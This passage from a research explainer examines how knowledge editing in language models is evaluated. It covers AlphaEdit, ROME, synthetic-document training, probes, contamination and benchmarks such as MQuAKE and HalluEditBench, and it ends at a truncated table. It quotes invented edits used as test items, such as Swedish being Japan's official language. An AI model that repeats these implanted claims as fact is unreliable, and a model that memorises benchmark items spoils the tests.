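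Finally, they used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activations to tell true statements from false ones. They trained an ordinary probe on 200 general-knowledge statements. After either prompting or document training, the probe classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. The exceptions were again the most egregious claims.

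A stricter probe detected more of them. The researchers implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and also used 20 facts they hadn't implanted. They trained the probe on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. It detected most of the false claims but missed every after-cutoff claim and three of the five before-cutoff ones that came from document training. This doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the claims the probe detected, because the synthetic documents use words of surprise far more often than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have picked up traces of that.

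The four groups are only a rough guide to plausibility, so Slocum and colleagues also measured it for each claim, using the probability that the unedited model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions. That probability accounted for about 60 percent of the variation in most measures of how well document training worked. When every training document opened with a notice that it was synthetic and false, belief in the egregious claims fell but hardly changed for the others.

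Implausible facts are therefore harder to implant, at least with synthetic documents.

### Claims that were too easy, and an editor that failed on all of them

The unedited model already tended to favour many of the after-cutoff claims. Slocum and colleagues say they started from surprising real events, such as the fall of Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria in December 2024, and invented versions in which these events didn't happen. A model trained on earlier text would predict that Assad stayed in power, so it needs little editing to state that an uprising failed.

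High scores on such claims are weak evidence that an edit worked. If a model favors the false version 80 percent of the time before the edit and 95 percent afterwards (made-up figures), only 15 points come from the edit. Refusals also complicate the comparison. On open-ended questions about events after the cutoff, the unedited model refused to answer about half the time and the document-trained model about a fifth of the time, and the scores cover only the questions each model answered.

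The Syrian example also shows that true facts can be less plausible than false ones. The real update, that Assad had fallen, would probably have been harder to implant than the invented one.

AlphaEdit did poorly in all four groups, so implausibility can't be the main reason it failed. If it were, AlphaEdit should have done well on claims like the one about Dustin Johnson, which synthetic documents implanted without much trouble.

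The format of the claims may explain some of the failure. AlphaEdit needs a short subject and a short object, and Slocum and colleagues had to fit detailed stories into that form. One claim was about the margin by which a Kansas abortion amendment passed in 2022. If the edit says only "the amendment", the model can't connect it with the other edits about the same vote. If the edit includes all the details, the key that AlphaEdit computes represents the whole sentence instead of the subject. Giving AlphaEdit many rewordings of each claim didn't consistently help.

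A fairer test would use plausible facts that fit the triple format, such as FictBio's facts about fictional officeholders. AlphaEdit still failed on these when the model had to reason before answering.

### Models that recall an edit and then call it fictional

Gao and colleagues tested Qwen3 32B with and without written reasoning, on FictBio and MQuAKE's invented edits. They first removed the invented edits they considered most absurd, including all those that changed a country's continent or capital. One of these made Goroka, a town in Papua New Guinea, the capital of Denmark. This left 341 edits and 756 multi-hop questions.

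The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last two rows are for their own method in its answer-only form, which trains the model on final answers without the reasoning that led to them.

| | FictBio, direct | FictBio, with reasoning | MQuAKE, direct | MQuAKE, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, efficacy | 90.3 | 5.3 | 78.0 | 24.7 |
| AlphaEdit, efficacy | 96.5 | 17.5 | 97.6 | 35.5 |
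| Answer-only training, efficacy | 100 | 98.2 | 98.6 | 72.3 |
| Answer-only training, multi-hop | 93.8 | 94.4 | 89.0 | 43.6 |

With answer-only training, reasoning made almost no difference on the plausible edits but halved multi-hop accuracy on the invented ones. Some of the model's written reasoning shows how this happens. One edit made Swedish the official language of Japan, and the question was what the official language is in the country where the author of the manga *Naruto* is a citizen. The model worked out that the country was Japan and recalled that its language was Swedish, but then wrote that the language was in reality Japanese and answered "Japanese".

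Another edit changed the spouse of Harry Kendall Thaw, an American who died in 1947, to Vishal Bhardwaj, an Indian film director born in 1965. The model's output mentioned this marriage but described it as fictional and gave the name of Thaw's real wife instead.

Gao and colleagues conclude that writing out the reasoning exposes the conflict between an implausible edit and the model's older knowledge. Llama 3.1 70B fits this explanation, since it writes much shorter reasoning and its multi-hop accuracy on the invented edits fell only from 84.8 to 78.3 percent.

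The examples don't show how many of the failures happened this way, and the two sets differ in other ways. There were 341 invented edits but only 38 plausible ones, and a MQuAKE question can depend on up to four edits. But having to combine several new facts probably isn't the cause, since accuracy on the FictBio questions that require two or three new facts rose from 71.9 to 99.0 percent when the model reasoned.

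Training can also overcome the resistance. When Gao and colleagues trained Qwen3 on full reasoning as well as answers, its multi-hop accuracy on the invented edits was 83.0 percent with reasoning. Slocum and colleagues trained the same model on documents to implant six claims, and it switched between the truth and the implanted claim during its reasoning in at most 10 percent of cases. It usually switched towards the truth on egregious claims and towards the implanted claim on more plausible ones.

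ROME and AlphaEdit both lost more accuracy on the plausible edits than on the invented ones when the model reasoned, which doesn't fit the idea that implausibility causes the failure. FictBio's edits replace well-known officeholders, and the real name may come up as the model reasons about the country. For example, after AlphaEdit's edit made the fictional Marek Lepp president of Estonia, the model reasoned its way to Alar Karis, the real president.

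Even a plausible edit can look like fiction if no news story comes with it. In Gao and colleagues' method, a copy of the model sees the new fact and writes the training answers. In one case, they gave this copy a short biography of the fictional Cassandra Vane, but only a bare statement that she leads New York's city government. The copy wrote that this was probably a fictional scenario because the mayor was Eric Adams. A model trained on reasoning of this kind answered direct questions about FictBio's new facts correctly only 10.5 percent of the time when it reasoned. The figure was 100 percent when the copy had seen a full news story.

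The same could happen with true updates. Zohran Mamdani became mayor of New York in January 2026, but a model whose training text ends in 2023 has learned from text that names Eric Adams as mayor. The true update conflicts with that text just as much as the invented one does, and the model has no basis for distinguishing them.

It isn't clear that returning to the old answer should count as a failure. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, point out that editing tests don't separate cases where a model should accept whatever it is given from cases where it should reject false information from an untrustworthy source. If a model is edited to say that Japan's official language is Swedish and still answers Japanese, it is doing what most users would want. The test marks that answer wrong because the tester wanted to measure control over the model,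 which is a separate goal from keeping it up to date.

### How often the old facts appear in Wikipedia

Zheng and colleagues estimated how familiar the old facts are to a model by counting, for each edit, the Wikipedia articles that mention both the subject and its original object, such as the United Kingdom and Europe. In MQuAKE's invented edits, 38.43 percent of these pairs appear together in at least 1,000 articles. The figure is 10.16 percent for CounterFact and 0.39 percent for ParallelEvents, where many of the entities are new.

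They then fine-tuned LLaMA 3.1 8B on invented edits whose original pairs often appear together. The model correctly answered only 17.86 percent of questions about related facts. They attribute this to contradictions between the edits and what the model had already learned.

This accuracy is low, but contradictions may not be the reason. Models edited with ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit answered only 3 to 4 percent of FictBio's multi-hop questions correctly without reasoning, even though FictBio's edits are plausible. To isolate the effect of contradiction, a tester would have to compare the familiar pairs with rarer ones, or with real updates to equally familiar facts.

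The count also ignores the relation between the two names. The United Kingdom and Boris Johnson probably appear together in well over 1,000 articles too, yet replacing Johnson as prime minister is the kind of edit people want. A high count shows that the old association is strong, which can also be true of real updates.

In CounterFact, 90 percent of the edits change facts that appear in fewer than 1,000 articles, so most of them test a model less severely than the Louvre example suggests.

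### Which football championship would the United Kingdom enter?

Even if a model fully accepted an implausible edit, the tester would still have to decide what follows from it. One of MQuAKE's edits moves the United Kingdom from Europe to Oceania. Zheng and colleagues conclude that, after this edit, a question about which countries are likely to win the 2028 European football championship becomes inconsistent or impossible to answer.

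Suppose the question is simply which continental championship the British teams enter. (England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have separate teams.) The answer depends on what the edit means:

| What the edit might mean | Championship | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Geographers redefine Oceania, and the islands stay where they are | European Championship | Football's governing bodies have no reason to act |
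| The islands move to the South Pacific | European Championship, at least for now | Membership doesn't have to follow geography: Israel plays in Europe |
| The islands have always been in the South Pacific | Oceania's Nations Cup | New Zealand enters it |
| The islands have always been there, but the teams want stronger opponents | Asian Cup | Australia left Oceania's confederation for Asia's in 2006 |

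The third and fourth readings cause further problems. English clubs wrote the first widely used rules of football in 1863. If Britain had always been in the South Pacific, the sport might have developed differently, and there might be no European Championship.

Scoring against either answer would reveal little about the editor. If the expected answer were "Oceania's Nations Cup", a model would be marked wrong for reasoning that Britain's teams would stay where they were, while "European Championship" would reward a model that had ignored the edit completely.

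Real changes in football don't have this problem. Australia joined the Asian confederation in 2006, and anyone can look up its next continental tournament, the 2007 Asian Cup.

Hase and colleagues discuss David Lewis's 1979 proposal for working out what else would be true if a new fact were true, which is to imagine the world most similar to ours in which it is. This sometimes works well, but often several worlds seem about equally similar. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau were compatriots, for example, both might be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. An editor that changed neither man's nationality would clearly have missed a consequence of the new fact, but nobody can say what probability the model should give to Obama being Canadian.

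More extreme edits are even harder to score. Hase and colleagues ask whether, if the moon were made of cheese, the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and reported it as rock. They think researchers should still want to test whether an editor can change such basic beliefs, since these are the hardest cases. This complicates the argument for using invented facts as a stress test, because an edit that contradicts more facts is a harder test for the editor but leaves fewer follow-up questions with an answer that a tester can defend.

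The problem is worse because an edit such as "The Space Needle is in London" comes with no source or explanation. Someone who read this in a newspaper would look for clues about whether the tower had moved or the writer had made a mistake, but most editing methods receive only the sentence.

Some of these difficulties also affect true facts. Suppose biologists discover a new species and establish that it is a vertebrate. This should change the probability that it is venomous, but Hase and colleagues note that even experts might disagree about how much. Similarly, if a prime minister really moved out of 10 Downing Street, we couldn't infer the new address from that fact alone.

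Questions about real updates can also have right answers that a model couldn't work out from the edit. In the spring of 2022, Rishi Sunak was chancellor of the exchequer. A model from that time that learns he is now prime minister has good reason to think someone else is chancellor, but no way to know that it is Jeremy Hunt. A tester could look up Hunt's name, but marking the model wrong for not giving it would be as unfair as the football question.

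### Invented edits that contradict each other

Invented facts can contradict each other, unlike true facts about the same moment. This matters once a tester applies many edits to the same model.

One MQuAKE edit moves the University of Glasgow to Beijing. Another question might depend on the university's location but come with a different set of edits, so its expected answer still assumes that the university is in Glasgow. Both expected answers are correct if the tester applies each question's edits separately, but if the tester applies all the edits together, a model that has learned every edit will get the second question wrong. Methods that look up stored edits are especially prone to this error, because they may retrieve the move to Beijing whenever the university comes up.

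In *MQuAKE-Remastered*, Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025) audited the benchmark and corrected conflicting edits. Such conflicts can change which editor scores best, because they lower the scores of the editors that apply edits most consistently. (This is not the Zhong who led the work on the original MQuAKE.)

*Propagation and Pitfalls* (Hua, Guo and colleagues, 2024) introduces *ReCoE*, a benchmark that tests reasoning about edits and removes some contradictions in advance. It covers six types of question, such as comparing, counting and sorting. One question asks whether the Chicago Blackhawks or the Pittsburgh Penguins have won more Stanley Cups. The true answer is Chicago, so Claude proposed Pittsburgh as the false one. For comparisons like this, the researchers swap the subjects of the supporting facts, which would give each team the other's record. For counting questions, they change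 the numbers. They discard any question where a swap makes the new facts contradict each other.

This keeps the facts within each question consistent with each other, but not with the other facts in the model. A model may also have learned who won the trophy each year, and those results still add up to more wins for Chicago. If it counts them and answers "Chicago", the test marks the edit as failed even though the model reasoned sensibly.

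This may not happen often in practice. On ReCoE, the accuracy of Gao and colleagues' answer-only method fell from 78.9 to 73.6 percent when Qwen3 reasoned, a much smaller drop than on MQuAKE. Hua and colleagues also found that some failures on ReCoE happened simply because models edited with MEMIT often wrote incoherent text, a problem that replacing the false facts with true ones wouldn't fix.

### Choosing questions that have an answer

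One solution is to ask only about facts that the edit entails. If W(e) is the set of worlds that a reasonable person might imagine after hearing edit e, a question q is fair only if it has the same answer a in all of them:

answer(q, w) = a for every w in W(e)

After an edit moves the United Kingdom to Oceania, the question "On which continent is the country whose capital is London?" passes this test because all four readings in the football table give "Oceania". The championship question fails because the readings give three different answers.

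This rule keeps many of the simpler multi-hop questions, although the tester still has to assume that the other facts in the chain stay the same. James Watt's supposed creation of *WALL-E* shows how unreliable that assumption can be. The bigger drawback is that most of the consequences people care about are only likely. For instance, an election may make a tax rise more likely without guaranteeing it. A test limited to entailed facts can't show whether a model has updated its expectations.

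Another solution is to describe the altered world in enough detail to settle the questions, as Slocum and colleagues do with their universe contexts. If gravity follows an inverse cube law, either the length of Earth's year changes or something else keeps it the same, and the context can specify which. For the football question, a paragraph could explain that geographers had redefined Oceania and that the British teams would still play in Europe.

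Extra detail also makes edits more successful. Gao and colleagues compared news-style background stories with bare facts, using answer-only training and letting Qwen3 reason before it answered:

| | Bare facts | Background stories |
|---|---|---|
| FictBio, efficacy | 85.1 | 98.2 |
| FictBio, multi-hop | 81.7 | 94.4 |
| MQuAKE, efficacy | 14.1 | 72.3 |
| MQuAKE, multi-hop | 16.3 | 43.6 |

The stories helped much more with the invented edits than with the plausible ones. This could be because the stories explain how the new fact fits with other facts, or because a news story is more convincing than a bare statement.

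But a detailed description changes what the test measures. If it includes which championship the British teams enter, a correct answer may show only that the model can recall the description. Detail also puts editors like AlphaEdit at a disadvantage, since they have to break the description into separate triples. And no description can cover everything. The one about football would still leave open whether Britain could enter the Eurovision Song Contest, since Australia competes despite being outside Europe.

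Hase and colleagues build a small world from names and relations in Wikidata, but decide for themselves how some facts depend on others. For example, where a person studied affects their likely occupation, and where they were born affects their likely citizenship. They generate sentences about this world, train a language model on them from scratch, and fit a Bayesian model to the same sentences. After an edit, the Bayesian model gives the exact probability that each related fact should have.

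Suppose 80 percent of the people who attended an architecture school are architects (an invented figure), and an edit adds the fact that someone of unknown occupation studied there. The edited language model should then give a probability of about 80 percent that this person is an architect. If it names the right school but gives "architect" a probability of 10 percent, it has learned the fact but not its consequence. Because the target is a probability, the test can cover likely consequences as well as certain ones.

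The edited models' probabilities consistently differed from the correct ones. Errors in the answer key can't explain this, and neither can extensive training on text that places Britain in Europe, since the models were trained only on the generated sentences. Poor generalization therefore occurs even without the problems specific to absurd edits. But this precise test relied on models far simpler than Llama or Qwen and a world with only ten relations.

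## Does the model already know the answer?

Hase and colleagues wrote all the text that their small models learned from, so they knew which facts were new to each model. Someone who tests a real update on Llama or Qwen rarely has that information. If the training text already reports that Rishi Sunak became prime minister, a model that answers "Rishi Sunak" after the edit may have given the same answer without it. This problem, which researchers call contamination, usually makes an editor look better than it is, by an amount that differs between models.

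### How known facts raise the score

Suppose a model already knows a share k of the new facts in a test. Editing can damage existing knowledge, so let q be the probability that the model still gets a known fact right after the edit. Let p be the probability that an edit succeeds when the fact is new to the model. The expected score S is then

S = kq + (1 − k)p

The tester wants to know p, the editor's success rate on facts the model doesn't already know, but the score also depends on q, the success rate on facts it does know. Suppose an editor with p = 0.5 and q = 0.95 is tested on two models. The newer model already knows 40 percent of the facts, so its score is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.68. The older one knows 10 percent, so its score is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.545. The newer model looks easier to edit because it scores 13.5 points higher, although the editor is no better at adding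 new facts to it.

Contamination also makes good and bad editors' scores more alike. If two editors have the same q, the gap between their scores is only (1 − k) times the gap between their values of p. In *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 2 7B on three widely used datasets before and after editing. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. FT-L is fine-tuning with limited weight changes, and FT-M is a version that trains on the whole new answer instead of just its last token. The last column estimates p for WikiBio, a set of biographical facts.

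| Editor | Recent Wikidata facts | zsRE | WikiBio | WikiBio, estimated p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 37.5 | 61.4 | – |
| FT-L | 56.3 | 53.8 | 66.7 | 14 |
| MEMIT | 97.1 | 95.9 | 94.7 | 86 |
| ROME | 97.4 | 96.9 | 95.9 | 89 |
| FT-M | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100 |
| LoRA | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100 |

The estimate treats the score before editing as k and assumes that editing damages no known facts, so q = 1 and p = (S − k)/(1 − k). Although FT-L scored 66.7 percent on WikiBio, it seems to have fixed only about one in seven of the facts that Llama 2 got wrong. ROME's lead over FT-L grows from 29 points when measured by S to about 76 points when measured by p.

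The score before editing can overstate what a model knows. An unedited GPT-J scored 27.8 percent on zsRE with the word-by-word check, but Pohl and colleagues found the expected answer in only 6.6 percent of the texts it wrote. The word-by-word check supplies the correct preceding words, so a model given "Rishi" will probably predict "Sunak" and earn half the marks without having learned that he became prime minister. Comparing two probabilities is even less reliable, since an unedited model can give the new object the higher probability without having learned the fact. A tester who wants to estimate k should look at the answers the model writes.

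### MQuAKE-T after three years

Contamination was already a problem when Zhong and colleagues built MQuAKE. They tested weight editors on GPT-J and Vicuna 7B, but used only GPT-J for the real updates in MQuAKE-T because they thought Vicuna, the newer model, had probably already learned the new facts.

They ran their own method, MeLLo, on Vicuna with the real updates. The table gives MeLLo's multi-hop accuracy when its memory holds the edits for one question at a time and when it holds the edits for every question in the set.

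| Edits in the memory | GPT-J | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, one question | 38.9 | 38.7 |
| Invented, all 3,000 questions | 14.2 | 10.0 |
| Real, one question | 85.9 | 84.4 |
| Real, all 1,868 questions | 30.7 | 51.3 |

Vicuna clearly beat GPT-J only on real updates with a full memory. Contamination would explain this. MeLLo has more trouble finding the right edit in a large memory, and when it fails, the model gives its own answer. That answer counts as wrong for an invented edit, but it may be right for a real update if Vicuna saw the new fact in training. If Vicuna were better at using the memory, it should have clearly beaten GPT-J on the invented edits too.

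The problem is now much worse. In *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5 7B, a 2024 model. Before any editing, it gave the new answer to 60.8 percent of MQuAKE-T's two-hop questions and 1.5 percent of the two-hop questions about invented edits. With k = 0.608 and q = 0.95, an editor that never added an unknown fact would still score 58 percent.

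Li and colleagues also argue that editing can damage facts the model has already learned. They measured how often an edited model gives the new answer, then contradicts it and doesn't return to it. They asked about each fact directly and with a multiple-choice question that included both the old and the new answer. On MQuAKE-T, edited models reversed themselves this way in up to 33.7 percent of cases after editing with WISE and 30.1 percent with AlphaEdit. In one example, Qwen named Humza Yousaf as the head of Scotland's government, then answered that the first minister was still Nicola Sturgeon.

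These figures don't establish that editing harmed what Qwen already knew. Qwen got about 39 percent of the two-hop questions wrong before editing, so all the contradictions could involve facts it hadn't learned. Separate results for known and unknown facts would show whether editing did harm what it knew.

Even a model that fails MQuAKE-T before editing may be contaminated. A model trained in 2025 may well answer with Sunak's successor, Keir Starmer. That answer would count as wrong, so the model would appear to lack the new fact, and editing in Sunak would then replace a newer answer with an older one.

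### Dated text, newer snapshots and filtering

One remedy is to use only changes that happened after the model's training text ends. Ammar Khodja and colleagues did this by starting WikiFactDiff just after the end of the Pile, the training text of GPT-NeoX and the Pythia models. The Pile was published in full, so a tester could check whether a suspicious fact appears in it. However, these models are several years old, and most developers of current models don't publish their training text. They may give a cutoff date, but later training, for example on conversations with users, can add newer facts.

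Comparing dates can also miss what a model already knows, because people often write about a change before it happens. Joe Biden took office just after WikiFactDiff's start date, but he had won the election in November 2020. A model trained on news from that December could easily answer "Joe Biden" when asked who the next president would be, so an edit that names him as president would teach it less than the dates suggest.

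Testers can instead keep making new tests from later copies of Wikidata. Zheng and colleagues object that this is expensive and makes it harder to compare models with different cutoffs. Suppose one team tests an editor on a 2024 model with changes from 2025, and another tests it on a 2026 model with changes from late 2026. If the second score is higher, the newer model may be easier to edit, or the later changes may be easier. Testing both models on the later changes would fix this, but the teams would have to redo every earlier experiment each time a new model came out.

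If a model is recent, there has also been little time for facts to change. WikiFactDiff covers nearly 26 months and contains 32,875 replacements. Ammar Khodja and colleagues kept only one in fourteen of the population figures for their experiments, which left 10,412 replacements, so about 24,000 of the original replacements must have been population figures. The rest amount to roughly 340 a month. At that rate, six months would supply about 2,000, which is enough for many experiments but far fewer than CounterFact's 21,919.

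Filtering out questions that models can already answer doesn't require any knowledge of the training text. Yang and colleagues did this with WikiBigEdit, dropping every question that any of the tested models could answer. This removes most of the contamination that matters for the score, but it also removes questions about popular subjects more often, because models can answer more of those.

Suppose a set has 200 facts about famous subjects and 800 about obscure ones, and the models can answer 80 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second. The filter leaves 40 famous facts and 720 obscure ones, so the famous share falls from 20 percent to about 5 percent. This could change which editor looks best. In RippleEdits, ROME did far worse on popular subjects than on random ones when the questions required a logical consequence of the edit. People are also more likely to ask about famous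 subjects, most of which the filter removes.

The filtered set also depends on which models the testers chose. If each of three models could answer 30 percent of the questions, and their knowledge overlapped only by chance, the filter would drop 66 percent of the set. With ten such models, it would drop 97 percent. Real models' knowledge overlaps much more, so the loss would be smaller. But adding a model would still mean filtering again and rerunning the earlier experiments on the new set.

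Filtering also raises the share of errors in the answer key. Suppose 2 percent of 10,000 answers, or 200, are wrong. If the model gives the expected answer to 8,000 questions, removing those leaves 2,000. The model is unlikely to make the same mistakes as the database, so nearly all 200 wrong answers remain, and they now make up about 10 percent of the test. For instance, if Wikidata lists a company's old headquarters and the model gives the current one, the filter would keep that question.

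Simulated events avoid these costs, at least until they too enter the training data.

### HalluEditBench

Huang and colleagues built a benchmark, HalluEditBench, on which every model scores zero before editing. They collected 143,557 triples from Wikidata in September 2024, covering 26 topics in nine domains, such as business, health and geography. They removed questions with several right answers, put the rest to three models and, for each model, kept the questions it got wrong. This gave 12,619 facts for Llama 2 7B, 13,210 for Llama 3 8B and 14,366 for Mistral 7B. The final benchmark uses about 2,000 of these facts per model.

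One example corrects the name of OpenAI's chief scientist from Ilya Sutskever to Jakub Pachocki, who took over in 2024. Others correct a model's mistakes about facts that have never changed, so the benchmark is closer to the corrections that Hase and colleagues recommended in 2021 than to a test of recent events.

GPT-4o wrote the follow-up questions, and the researchers checked them by hand. Some reword the original question, turn it into a yes-or-no or multiple-choice question, or swap the subject and object. Others require up to six hops, or ask about something else about the same subject, such as OpenAI's chief executive. In a final test, the user spends up to ten turns telling the edited model that its answer is wrong.

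Huang and colleagues tested seven editors: the five in the earlier table, simple in-context editing, and GRACE, which stores edits in a separate memory attached to one layer and uses them when a question seems close enough to a stored edit. On the original questions, the order from worst to best was generally FT-L, FT-M, MEMIT, ROME, LoRA, in-context editing and GRACE.

FT-M's score changed the most. It had scored 100 percent on all three older sets, ahead of ROME and MEMIT, but with Llama 2 and Mistral it scored only about 60 percent on HalluEditBench, behind ROME and MEMIT. MEMIT's score also dropped. Huang and colleagues conclude that scores on older tests may be an unreliable guide to whether editing corrects real mistakes.

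This is probably right, but contamination can't explain FT-M's drop. An editor can score 100 percent only if it succeeds on every fact, known or unknown, so FT-M's p must have been 100 percent on the older sets. ROME's p must have been at least 89 percent on each of them. HalluEditBench's facts may be harder to add, or its scoring may be stricter. Huang and colleagues took the scoring for the older sets from another team's work, so the two sets of results may not be directly comparable. Removing known facts is still worthwhile because it shows how little an editor like FT-L does, but it explains only part of the difference between the old and new results.

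The results changed more on the follow-up questions. GRACE did best on the original questions, but on reworded and restructured ones it made the models less accurate than they were before editing. Only in-context editing clearly improved these scores. On multi-hop questions, in-context editing helped a little, and most of the other editors made the models worse. FT-M had weak efficacy but was among the best at preserving other facts, with about 80 percent of answers unchanged on Mistral. Models edited with in-context editing or GRACE readily changed their new answers when challenged.

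The unedited models got some of the follow-up questions right even though they had failed every original question. Much of this could be luck on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, but the models also answered some plain rewordings correctly, so asking a question once doesn't reliably show what a model knows. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models had memorised some of the multi-hop answers directly, but the models may also have guessed. In the example the researchers gave GPT-4o, six hops lead from Amazon's founder, through his former wife's university, to the United States, which anyone might guess for a question about an American company.

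### Are invented facts immune?

An invented fact is almost certainly new to a model when the tester makes it up. Pohl and colleagues assume this when they say that CounterFact's targets wouldn't have been in the training data. But testers publish their test sets, other researchers copy them, and papers print the examples. If a model is trained on the web in 2026, its training data may include several texts that place the Louvre in Rome.

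Nobody seems to have tested directly whether models have learned these published fictions, but the indirect evidence is reassuring. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B both came out more than a year after MQuAKE, and in Li and colleagues' experiments each gave the invented answer to only 1.5 percent of the two-hop questions before editing.

A low score before editing doesn't rule out contamination, because all the ordinary text that puts the Louvre in Paris outweighs a few copies of a benchmark. The model might still have learned a weak link between the museum and Rome, and an editor would then need a smaller change to make "Rome" the top answer. In the formula, contamination with real facts mainly raises k, while contamination with invented ones could raise p.

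A tester could check whether a model has already learned the published false facts by making up new ones and comparing the results. CounterFact moves Leonardo Balada's workplace to Paris, so the tester could write a second edit that moves it to Vienna, and do the same for a thousand other records. GPT-J was released in 2021, before CounterFact existed, so any difference between the two groups on GPT-J would come from the choice of cities and names. If the published edits had a larger advantage on a recent model than on GPT-J, that would be good evidence that the recent model had learned them.

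The model may also not have known the original fact. Changing the city where Balada worked from Pittsburgh to Paris is supposed to test whether an editor can replace one answer with another. If the model never learned where Balada worked, the edit adds a fact instead of replacing one, and its success is weak evidence that the editor can override old knowledge.

Zhong and colleagues kept only chains of facts that GPT-J could recall in full. When they asked Vicuna the same questions before editing, it recalled every fact in only 62.4 percent of the chains. If each chain had three facts and the failures were independent, Vicuna would recall about 85 percent of the individual facts.

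Gaps like these can make an editor look worse on one model than on another. After MEMIT's edits, GPT-J answered 7.0 percent of the invented multi-hop questions correctly and Vicuna 4.9 percent. Before editing, GPT-J had answered 40.5 percent of the original versions correctly and Vicuna 30.2 percent. The two models therefore kept nearly the same share of their original accuracy, about 17 percent for GPT-J and 16 percent for Vicuna.

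### Asking before editing

Testers therefore need to check what the model answers before both real and invented edits, preferably by wording each question several ways. Gao and colleagues did this for the old facts in FictBio. For real updates, testers can also use the answers to sort the edits instead of throwing some away. The table shows how this would work for the edit from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak.

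| Model's answer before the edit | What the edit tests |
|---|---|
| Boris Johnson | Replacing an outdated answer |
| Rishi Sunak | Leaving a known fact intact |
| Keir Starmer | Replacing a newer answer with an older one |
| Someone else, or a different name each time | Correcting a mistake or filling a gap |

The score for the first group is the best measure of updating. The second group gives q, which a filtered test can't measure. q matters because someone updating a model will probably apply a whole list of recent changes without checking which ones the model has already learned. An editor that breaks a tenth of the known facts could do more harm than good on a fairly new model. With k = 0.9, q = 0.9 and p = 0.8, for example, accuracy on the list would fall from 90 to 89 percent.

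Sorting the edits also lets testers use the same facts for every model, although the groups will differ in size and difficulty from model to model. If only 50 of 1,000 updates are new to a recent model, the estimate of p will have a margin of error of up to 14 points, which is too wide to tell most of the leading editing methods apart.

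## What kinds of change can a swapped fact represent?

Every edit in CounterFact swaps one object for another, such as Rome for Paris. A change of prime minister has the same form, but many real changes don't. When someone dies, a company launches a product or a footballer retires, the edit has to add a fact or remove one that is no longer true.

### Most real updates replace nothing

Ammar Khodja and colleagues sorted their 327,688 updates by type. One update covers everything that changed for a single subject and relation.

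| Type of change | Example | Updates | Share (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New relation for a known entity | A person dies and gains a date of death | 155,105 | 47.3 |
| New entity | ChatGPT is a language model | 132,857 | 40.5 |
| Replacement | Joe Biden replaces Donald Trump as head of government | 32,875 | 10.0 |
| Fact that ends with no successor | A player leaves a team without joining another | 2,798 | 0.9 |
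| New object alongside existing ones | An organisation gains another member | 1,533 | 0.5 |
| Other | Rarer, mixed cases | 2,520 | 0.8 |

Without the population figures, only about 8,700 replacements remain, or less than 3 percent of all the updates. They include changes like the Biden and Sunak edits.

These shares make replacements look rarer than they are. ChatGPT counts once for each relation it has, such as its type and its launch date, while a new president counts only once. The researchers also warn that some of the added relations may be old facts that someone entered late. People probably ask about a new president far more often than about most of the new entities.

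The definition of a replacement is also narrow, because it allows only one old object and one new one. Cristiano Ronaldo's move from Juventus to Al-Nassr doesn't qualify, since he also stayed in the Portuguese national team. An editor should remove Juventus, add Al-Nassr and keep Portugal.

Ammar Khodja and colleagues tested editors only on replacements, because existing editors couldn't handle other kinds of change. They found that editors do equally well on realistic and unrealistic edits, but replacements make up only a tenth of the changes they collected.

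The other types of change are difficult to represent. ROME searches for a value that makes the new object likely, but a fact that simply ends has no new object. ROME's formula also leaves out the old object, so it makes the same edit whether Al-Nassr is supposed to replace Juventus or join Portugal on the list. The usual efficacy score has a similar problem, because it tests whether the new object has become more probable than the old one, which need not happen if both are true.

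### Adding a fact or changing one

CounterFact's swaps often add a fact to the model instead of replacing one it knew. In *Long-form evaluation of model editing*, Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues (2024) found that, in a sample of 100 CounterFact edits, only 8 percent changed something GPT-J already knew, and 18 percent changed something the chat version of Llama 2 7B knew. Most of the rest gave the model a fact about something it had no correct answer for. The sample is small, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but they are low enough to weaken the stress-test argument.

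Rosati and colleagues then compared inserting new facts with changing known ones. After editing a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, for example, they asked it for an article about the tower and another about the Champ de Mars, the park where the tower actually stands. Small models trained on ratings from people and GPT-4 scored each article from 1 to 7. New facts were slightly easier to insert than known facts were to change, but the articles written after inserting new facts were less consistent with other true facts about the subject. The researchers suggest that the model may not have learned those other facts either. The differences were small and didn't affect their comparison of editing methods.

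In one of their examples, an edit intended to change a fact about a person in effect added a second person. They used MEMIT to change the French writer Paul Guimard's birthplace to Russia. The edited model wrote about a Russian cosplayer of the same name, born in the 1980s, but its article on a related subject still described the original Guimard.

Changing the same fact repeatedly may also do more damage than adding new facts. Nguyen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates*. With F-Learning, a method that suppresses the old fact before training on the new one, the model lost 46 percent of unrelated knowledge after repeated revisions and 29 percent after additions. With their own method, CoRSA, the figures were 27 and 24 percent. CounterFact changes each fact only once, so it can't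 measure this difference.

### Learning about something new

In *Can LMs Learn New Entities from Descriptions?*, Onoe, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested whether models can learn about an entity from a one-sentence definition. They left out changes to existing entities because a change such as an organisation's new name could affect too many other facts.

Their easier test has 170 questions about television shows, natural disasters and invented people. For instance, after learning that *Dracula* is a horror serial, the model should complete "Dracula makes me feel" with "scared" and not "athletic". The harder test uses 1,000 sentences, each with a few words missing, from Wikipedia articles about entities that date from 2020 or 2021. The missing words often don't appear in the definition, so the researchers also report results for 152 sentences where they do.

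The table shows results for GPT-2 XL. For the Wikipedia sentences, it gives perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Method | Easier test (percent correct) | Wikipedia sentences (perplexity) | Missing words in the definition (perplexity) |
|---|---|---|---|
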